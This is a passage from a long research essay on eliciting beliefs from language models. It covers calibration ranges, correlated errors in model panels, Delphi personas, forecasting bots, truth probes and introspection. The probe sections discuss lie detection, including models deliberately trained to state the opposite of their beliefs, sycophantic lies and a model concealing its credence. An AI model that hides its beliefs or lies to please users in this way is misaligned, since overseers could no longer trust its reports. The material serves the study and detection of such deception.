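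The method widened the range from 20–30% to 7–43% using the model's errors on other questions. No instance stated the wider range, and the method would have produced it whatever the model believed. Suppose one model is 95% sure that the answer lies between 20% and 30%, while another is less sure but reports the same range. If they give the same answers to the seed questions, the method applies the same factor to both and produces the same corrected range.

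Epstein and colleagues suggest that models are more like the second. They propose that a model behaves as if it considered only the middle of its own distribution and ignored the extremes. If so, widening its ranges would bring them closer to the distribution the model already represents. But their main evidence is that the ranges are too narrow, which would also be true if the model had never represented the extremes.

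The model's choices could help tell these cases apart. If its belief were a bell curve with 95% of its probability between 7% and 43%, it would give the original range of 20% to 30% only about a 41% chance. Offered two bets with the same prize, it should then prefer betting that a half-red wheel lands on red to betting on that range. A model that is 95% sure of the range should bet on the range instead.

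## Does a panel of models work like a panel of experts?

A panel of experts cancels the errors that its members don't share, and it also brings together what different people know. A planning lawyer may know that the council never grants permits in winter, while an engineer may know that the pumps are on back order.

An analyst can build a panel out of language models by asking one model the same question repeatedly, giving one model several personas, or asking different models. Each method produces a set of estimates that looks like a panel's, but the set is less useful the more its estimates share the same errors.

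### How many experts is a panel worth?

Suppose each of $n$ experts is typically off by $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The expected squared error of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent experts would have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

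$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth about as much as 1.6 independent experts (10/6.4). The typical error of their average is 80% of a single expert's, compared with 32% for ten independent experts. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, and here that limit is 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The calculation assumes that the experts are equally good and that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Any bias they share adds to the error.

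Experts on human panels are not independent of one another either. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 panels by marking whether each expert's median was above or below the true answer to each seed question. They could reject independence in about half of the panels. Dependence tended to be clearest in the panels with more seed questions, so some of the others may have had too few to detect it.

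In a panel of eight experts on how releases from a nuclear accident disperse, the experts' marks had an average correlation of 0.55. All eight medians fell on the same side of the truth on 10 of the 23 seed questions. Independent experts with the same individual leanings would have all erred in the same direction on fewer than one question. Among five investment managers forecasting office rents, the average correlation was 0.32.

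### Asking one model again

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open models for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 samples from the same model. The errors of two samples had a correlation of 0.91, so a team of thirty was equivalent to 1.1 independent members. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered independently around the truth.

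Samples from one model don't influence one another, but they share the model's bias on each question, and making the answers more varied doesn't remove it. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of their models, the answers spread more than four times as widely, but the panel's error changed by about 1% at most. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and turned reasoning off, so the exact figures may not hold for the best current models.

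### Asking different models

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for an analyst who wants a panel of the best models.

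The questions may explain part of this. A plausible wrong option can lead otherwise dissimilar models to the same mistake, and if the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be marked wrong.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but among 15 models some will be right by luck, so this figure overstates what a better voting method could achieve.

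The average correlation can also hide the failures that matter most, those shared by every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.38 among 15 leading models on hard exam questions. A standard formula that assumes a single common cause for the correlation predicts that all 15 would fail together on 0.5% of questions. They all failed on 6 of 200, or 3%. Six is a small number, but even the low end of the margin of error, 1.1%, is about twice the prediction.

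Models that answer questions about images show how much a shared developer matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. The table converts these measurements into what ten members would count for:

| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Ten members count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of one model, Fermi problems | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |
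| Different models, Fermi problems | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Models in one family, image questions | *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Models in different families, image questions | *Hidden Clones* | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Leading models, hard exam questions | *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Human experts on nuclear releases | Kallen and Cooke | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Human investment managers | Kallen and Cooke | 0.32 | 2.6 |

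Some of these correlations use the size of the errors and others only whether an answer was right or too high, so small differences in the table mean little. Repeated samples clearly add the least information per answer. Errors in a panel of different models seem about as correlated as those in these two human panels. Kallen and Cooke chose the human panels as illustrations, and they may not be typical.

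Even a panel of different models may not beat its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of their models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of the five, but no mixture did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

### Pooled forecasts

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early test of model panels as forecasters, took the median of twelve models' forecasts on each of 31 questions. These medians were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, though, only a large difference would have shown up.

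Later studies were less encouraging. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds and concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

That comparison may be unfair to the models. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters' errors on the same event share the outcome. Suppose two people forecast the same events, which happen half the time, and each forecast is 0.5 plus independent random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of $0.25/(0.25+0.04) \approx 0.86$. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share a bias, and the human range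 is comparable only if it was calculated the same way. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of 11 points.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 94 events that were settled after the models' training ended. The models could not search for news. The simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula that learned weights from earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were unlike the others' rather than to the more accurate models, and nine of the weights were negative.

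Douven concludes that the formula gains by exploiting the differences between the models' errors. But a score of 0.241 is barely better than you would get by always answering 50%, and much of the gain may come from making overconfident forecasts more moderate. Douven derived one very simple formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's. It scored 0.243, and its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%.

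### Bots against professionals

Forecasting bots, which are programs built on language models, have since become much better. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
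|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out luck ($p = 0.935$). Either team could still be several points better than the other, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a different comparison, reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

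Individual professionals still did very well in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together. They had taken nine of the top ten in the spring.

Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten, and the team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. Weak bots can pull an average away from the truth, and many of the 274 may run on the same few models. For an analyst who wants a good panel, choosing members by their track record therefore matters more than having many of them.

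### A Delphi study with five personas

*Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz, tests the easiest way to make a panel look varied, which is to have one model play five experts. For cybersecurity questions, the experts are a defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another instance of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and main arguments without saying who made them. The personas then revise their answers, and the analyst takes the mean or median.

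Lorenz and Fritz first checked the estimates against known results. They took three published tests of AI agents' hacking and security skills, hid one agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from descriptions of the agents and the other agents' results. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate.

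The models were probably not just remembering the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for success rates on one of the tests without showing the other agents' results, the errors were about three to four times as large. When they hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation on two of the tests became negative, so the estimates relied on knowing which agents are better.

These correlations are weak evidence about the Delphi method, because this part of the study used a single round, so the personas never saw a summary or revised their answers. The correlations also partly reflect easy distinctions. One test covered finding, exploiting and fixing security flaws. Its overall correlation was at least 0.95, but much of that came from knowing that agents are far better at fixing flaws than at finding them. Within each kind of task, the correlation averaged only 0.71.

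The personas' ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges without specifying a confidence level, so we can't say exactly how often the ranges should have contained the true rate. But a decision maker who treated them as near-certain bounds would often have been wrong.

### Comparing the panel with human experts

The full two-round procedure was compared with three studies of human experts. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, experts estimated an attacker's chance of successfully developing malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. Two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

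A study of ransomware by Barrett and colleagues gave more mixed results. The models' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of counts sometimes were not. The human experts expected 30 groups of attackers with the most capable AI help, up from 10 without it. The estimate from GPT-5.1's panel was 27, and the estimate from Opus 4.1's was 175.

The last comparison was with a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. They may have seen this study in training too, though they evidently didn't copy its answers.

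Nobody yet knows the right answers to these questions, so a close match with human experts is only indirect evidence of accuracy. When two human panels differ by 16.6 points, a panel of models cannot match both.

### Personas or different models?

In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz could separate the effect of the persona from that of the model. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, in which the personas read the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4.

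Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five security experts in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters". The panel's estimates changed on average by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, which is small compared with the gap between the two human panels. A persona, whether or not it has beliefs of its own, can change the vocabulary of an answer without adding knowledge.

These figures measure differences between estimates, not correlations between errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number. Five personas could give very different estimates and still all be wrong in the same direction. But because the differences here are so small, an analyst should expect a persona panel to be little more informative than repeated samples, and should spend money on a second model before a sixth persona.

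Giving the models on a panel different methods may reduce its error more than giving them different job titles. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team its own template for breaking up the problem, the team's error fell by 4.6%. This was one of six prompt changes they tested, and after correcting for the number of tests, they could not rule out that the drop was due to chance.

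### A straw man for human experts

A model can also join a human panel without a vote. In the summer of 2025, one elicitation practitioner tested ten models as "straw man" experts, whose answers a human group would compare with its own and argue about. Each model answered the SHELF questions five times on two topics, the length of the largest living giant squid and the effect of cleaner air on deaths in the UK. The models had to use only a dossier of evidence, as human experts would.

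All ten models gave coherent first answers with reasons. But when they were asked to check and revise their figures, about half sometimes changed a number in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. Their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, although they had all read the same dossier. One model regularly wrote more than 20,000 words, which was too much to read during a live session.

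The trial didn't score the answers for accuracy, so it shows that models can follow the protocol but not that their judgments are good. A model's confident draft estimate could also anchor the human participants, so the facilitator should collect their private estimates before showing them the model's.

### Learning or conformity?

A panel's estimates usually move closer together after discussion. The engineer should change his estimate if he learns from the lawyer that the permit will be late. But if he changes it only because everyone else's is lower, he may be discarding evidence that only he had. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite 2011 experiments by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's estimates made a group's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Later work found that the effect depends on who influences whom.

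Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of the same model debate for two further rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members ended up with the same number on at least half the questions. But the error shared by all samples of a model hardly changed.

They also ran a version in which each instance revised its answer without seeing anyone else's. This reduced the error by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for teams that saw one another's answers, a difference that could be chance. But the spread of answers nearly doubled when instances revised alone, while in the teams it fell by more than three quarters. Seeing the others' answers produced the agreement, and the small gain in accuracy came from having a second try. A software fault had shown some instances garbled versions of the others' answers,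 but excluding those teams didn't change this result.

Debate could add little within these teams, since every member had the same weights and the same evidence. It could do more for models that have read different documents. The study also included debates between different models, but the same fault affected nearly a third of those teams, and the researchers draw no conclusion from those debates.

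The ransomware study contains a clear case of conformity. The question was about the average ransom, and the evidence listed a payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts gave the amount for victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On Opus 4.1, the fifth persona read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier.

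The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment, which is what a facilitator hopes a lone dissenter will do. The Opus persona had less information, because the multiplication appeared only in the others' private reasoning and not in their written reasons. The summary therefore included their number but not the mistake behind it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000.

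People conform too. By the study's measure, disagreement fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 on the human ransomware panel and from 0.49 to 0.19 on Opus 4.1's. The human experts almost never mentioned the panel's average in their reasons, whereas both models did so in nearly half of theirs, which makes conformity easier to spot in a model. An analyst can look for revisions that cite only the average, and can rerun the second round with a summary of the arguments that omits the numbers.

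### What agreement is worth

Suppose five models each answer 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and all five say yes. If their errors were independent, each yes would multiply the odds of yes by four, bringing them to 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

Now suppose that the models give one shared answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.6. The chance that all five say yes is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.61$ if the answer is yes and $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.12$ if it is no. The odds are then only about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%, which is four percentage points higher than with one model.

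A model's agreement with people may not be independent confirmation either. Spiro compared how much models and human forecasters overestimated or underestimated the chance of events in each of five topics. Before ChatGPT came out, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that models may have picked up human biases from their training text. With only five topics, the correlation could be due to chance. But if models did pick up these biases, a model that agrees with a human panel may be repeating the panel's mistake.

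Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the models must be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz found that the spread of a panel's answers showed roughly where the uncertainty was greatest but not how large it was, and that mediation made the spread even smaller. They recommend instead using the first-round spread and the differences between base models. In the ransomware study, an analyst would have learned more about the uncertainty from the gap between GPT-5.1's 27 groups of attackers and Opus 4.1's 175 than from the narrow spread among five personas that had just read the same summary.

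## Can a belief be read from inside the model without asking?

All the techniques described so far rely on the model's answers to questions. An analyst who has the model's weights can also record its activations as it processes a text and look for signs of what it takes to be true, which nobody can do with a human expert. Keeling and Street set such techniques aside as exploratory, but the techniques would be most useful when a model says something other than what it believes.

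### Training a truth probe

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether it is true. A simple version of a method that Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023 works like this:

1. The analyst collects statements whose truth is settled, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and labels each one true or false.
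2. She feeds each statement to the model and records the activations for its last word at one layer, one of the dozens of successive stages in the computation. She uses the last word because earlier ones carry no information about what follows them.
3. The probe receives these activations without the text. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A total of 1.5 gives 0.82.
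4. A program adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. The model's own weights stay the same.
5. The analyst tests the probe on a topic that it wasn't trained on.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement.

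Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for Meta's LLaMA 30B. At one late layer, their best probes classified 73% to 97% of the statements correctly, depending on which topic they held back for testing.

### A probe without labels

Training with labels is limited to questions whose answers the analyst already knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the labels with a coherence condition from probability theory: the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that meets this condition.

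CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). The two texts end in different words, which has nothing to do with truth, so the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe to minimise

$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

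The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, which the second term penalises:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own outputs, adjusted for any general leaning towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples changed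 the model's output without removing the information that the probe used.

Even if CCS works, it can't measure credences. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 is coherent, but its loss is far higher than the loss for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could reveal yes-or-no beliefs at best.

### What else a probe can find

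Many properties besides truth satisfy the coherence condition. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that tracks the property has a CCS loss of zero. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd.

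The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and asked whether each review was positive. With the extra words, CCS and two similar methods were right about the reviews only half the time, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

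They then added the opinion of a character, as in "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer. Another experiment avoids this problem by using example questions in which Alice classifies texts correctly except when they are about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. A model that predicts text by many authors probably needs to represent what each of them thinks, and each author's opinions can be coherent.

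Labels help with such distractions, and the labelled probes in these experiments worked well. Labelled probes can still fail on simple negations, though. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell from 82% to 37%, worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose only to 57% when they added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data.

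Labels also depend on the analyst's own knowledge, so she can label only statements whose truth people have already settled. A probe that had learned to detect what is commonly believed would pass every test she could set, but it might still fail on the disputed question she wants to ask.

Levinstein and Herrmann's last objection applies even to a probe that forecasts well. Suppose a woman's uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, training adjusts a probe to predict well from the model's activations, but the model may use those activations quite differently. Their later standards therefore require the model itself to use a representation before it counts as a belief.

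### Repairs

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures under negation depend more on the model than on the probe. The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 got nearly every negated statement backwards, but the problem went away in the middle layers. That doesn't obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, which came from the last few layers of an older model. Probes generally seem to pick up more than wording. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers trained on the words alone performed close to chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements.

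Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, solve for the CCS direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random start. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to stop CCS from settling on whatever feature is most prominent. These changes make the search more reliable, but a search for coherence still can't distinguish the model's opinions from Alice's, because both are equally coherent.

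The most thorough test of the problem with characters is by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer questions as 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and as the default assistant. For each question they had a true answer and a false one, and measured how often a probe rated a random true answer above a random false one. They then put both answers after the persona's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away which was which. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

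| Training material for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 90% | 89% | 11% |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| The researchers' own mixture | 98% | 98% | 100% |

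Most of the earlier probes had partly learned to detect obedience, which usually goes together with truth in a model trained to be honest. The researchers' mixture breaks this link by including examples in which the model is told to answer wrongly, and labelling them by whether the answer is true. But some unknown confusions remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests for specific confusions, but scored only 17% when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

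Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes follow the default assistant's beliefs or the persona's, and the best probe clearly follows the assistant's. However, they kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly. On these questions the assistant's beliefs match the facts, so the test can't show that the probe would detect a false belief held by the assistant.

### Probe against stated probability

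An analyst who only wants good forecasts can train a probe to predict whether the model's answer will turn out right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with questions about news events. The first pair of columns shows how often each measure rated a random correct forecast above a random wrong one, and the second pair shows the calibration error:

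| Model | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated | Error, probe | Error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 76% | 76% | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77% | 67% | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78% | 69% | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated probabilities, but the comparison favours the probes. Each GLM probe was trained on nearly 12,000 forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected. In a test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did correct the stated confidence of a model already trained for calibration. The corrected confidence had an error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

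Rescaling the stated numbers can't change their order, so better ranking is stronger evidence that a probe finds something the model's report leaves out. In the mathematics test, the probe ranked answers correctly 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the best alternative. After the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning had revealed the answer or its probability, the probe's gain on the news questions was clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could be due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

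A probe that ranks well may still be detecting how difficult the question is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen models to predict, before the model answered, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared each probe with a classifier given only the words of the question. For factual recall, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked was no better than the classifier in 9 of 11 cases. The probe at the best layer beat the classifier in all 11, though choosing the best of 21 layers biases this comparison in the probe's favor.

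On the 842 questions with all three signals, the Brier score was 0.171 for stated confidence, 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement among the ten answers. An analyst who can run the model ten times may therefore not need to examine its internals.

### New topics

A probe is useful for elicitation only if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe still had an advantage on news from two new sources, though a smaller one. Its calibration error was 0.064 against 0.089 for sport, and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera.

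Other probes have transferred worse. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about common misconceptions ranked answers in three other sets correctly 39% to 66% of the time. Training on several sets together raised one model's results on science and common-sense questions by about 30 percentage points. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different factual-recall tasks worked on one another's tasks, but that most pairs of tasks had "near-orthogonal" truth directions, a term it uses loosely for any two directions more than 60 degrees apart.

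Probes may need to be trained on lies told to please the user to detect them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on each of five ordinary kinds of truth also worked on the others but missed these sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods in models that had not gone through post-training, so the training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make it represent the two more differently.

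The hardest test uses models whose hidden beliefs are known. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. Probes that had detected lies models were instructed to tell did far worse on these models. A separate model that only read the reasoning still scored 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in it.

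### Changing the signal

If a direction in the activations represents the model's confidence, shifting the activations along it should change what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the activations from 25 questions that the model had answered confidently and subtracted the average from 25 it had answered less confidently. They then added or subtracted a scaled version of this difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined fewer questions when they added it and more when they subtracted it.

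But they had sorted the 50 questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The direction may therefore reflect both confidence and a tendency to decline, which would make the result less surprising.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models, the rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 13 percentage points on the ranking measure. For token probabilities, the difference was about 2 points.

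Such a gap could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness, as long as the model later declined whenever the rating was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model declined but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model declined.

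Stated confidence may thus be partly a readiness to stand by an answer. This fits a result by Miao and Ungar, cited in *Not One Belief* (2026), that the direction behind stated confidence is nearly at right angles to the one that predicts accuracy, so a model could move far along one while hardly moving along the other. This makes it hard to identify a single credence, because the state that best tracks the truth may not be the one that drives the model's choices.

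Changing the evidence instead of the activations is a weaker test. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from their forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The probe can therefore reveal an influence that the model's written reasoning omits, but its reading and the stated probability may each respond to the missing article separately.

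### Can a model describe its own states?

Interviewing an expert assumes that she can tell what her credence is. This is hard to test in a model, because it can describe an inner life convincingly by drawing on what people have written about theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers get around this problem by creating the internal state themselves. They add a concept's activation pattern while the model processes an unrelated conversation, then ask whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials it names the concept. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model given the pattern for text in capitals reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

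*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a correct report as introspection only if changing the state would change the report, the model doesn't simply infer the state from odd things it has already written, and the report comes from a representation of the state itself. The last condition is the hardest to check, because planting a pattern for capital letters in the model could make words like "loud" more likely without the model representing anything about itself. The study kept the visible text fixed, planted patterns at different positions, and found internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred.

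Evidence from ordinary tasks is less encouraging. The survey describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Noticing a planted concept is also very different from reading off a credence of 0.7. A fairer test for elicitation would be to give a second model the same questions and the first model's answers, and ask it how likely each answer is to be right. If the second model's estimates predicted the first model's mistakes as well as the first model's own estimates did, the first model could be forecasting well without any access to its internal states.

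### When the probe and the report disagree

Suppose a model states a 30% chance that a dam gate will fail this year, while a truth probe gives 0.7 to "The gate will fail this year". The model may be concealing a higher credence. But the probe may have been trained on settled facts and be useless on forecasts, or it may be detecting what engineers usually write about old gates. The probe may also be producing a good forecast that the model itself doesn't use.

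Some of these explanations are easy to test. The analyst can check whether a classifier that sees only the words gives the same answer, whether the probe gives about 0.3 to the negated statement, and whether its reading changes when a character in the prompt says that the gate is safe. Comparing both numbers with what happened to similar gates would show which is the better forecast, but not which one the model believes.

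To find that out, she has to change the signal. She could push the activations along the probe's direction until the probe reads 0.3, and see whether the model stops recommending an urgent inspection. She would need to compare this with an equally large push in a random direction, since that might also change the advice. If only the push along the probe's direction changes the recommendation, and the model still states 30%, she has good evidence that the model acts on something it doesn't report. If neither the advice nor the stated 30% changes, the 0.7 is probably just a forecast that the probe computes from the model's activations.

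## Is there one belief behind a model's words and choices, and whose is it?

A model can give a dam gate a 30% chance of failing and recommend an urgent inspection without contradicting itself, because a 30% risk is more than enough to justify one if a failure would flood a village. To check a model's stated probability against its choices, an analyst therefore needs a test that works without knowing how heavily the model weighs a missed failure against a wasted inspection.

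### Two tests for an unknown set of preferences

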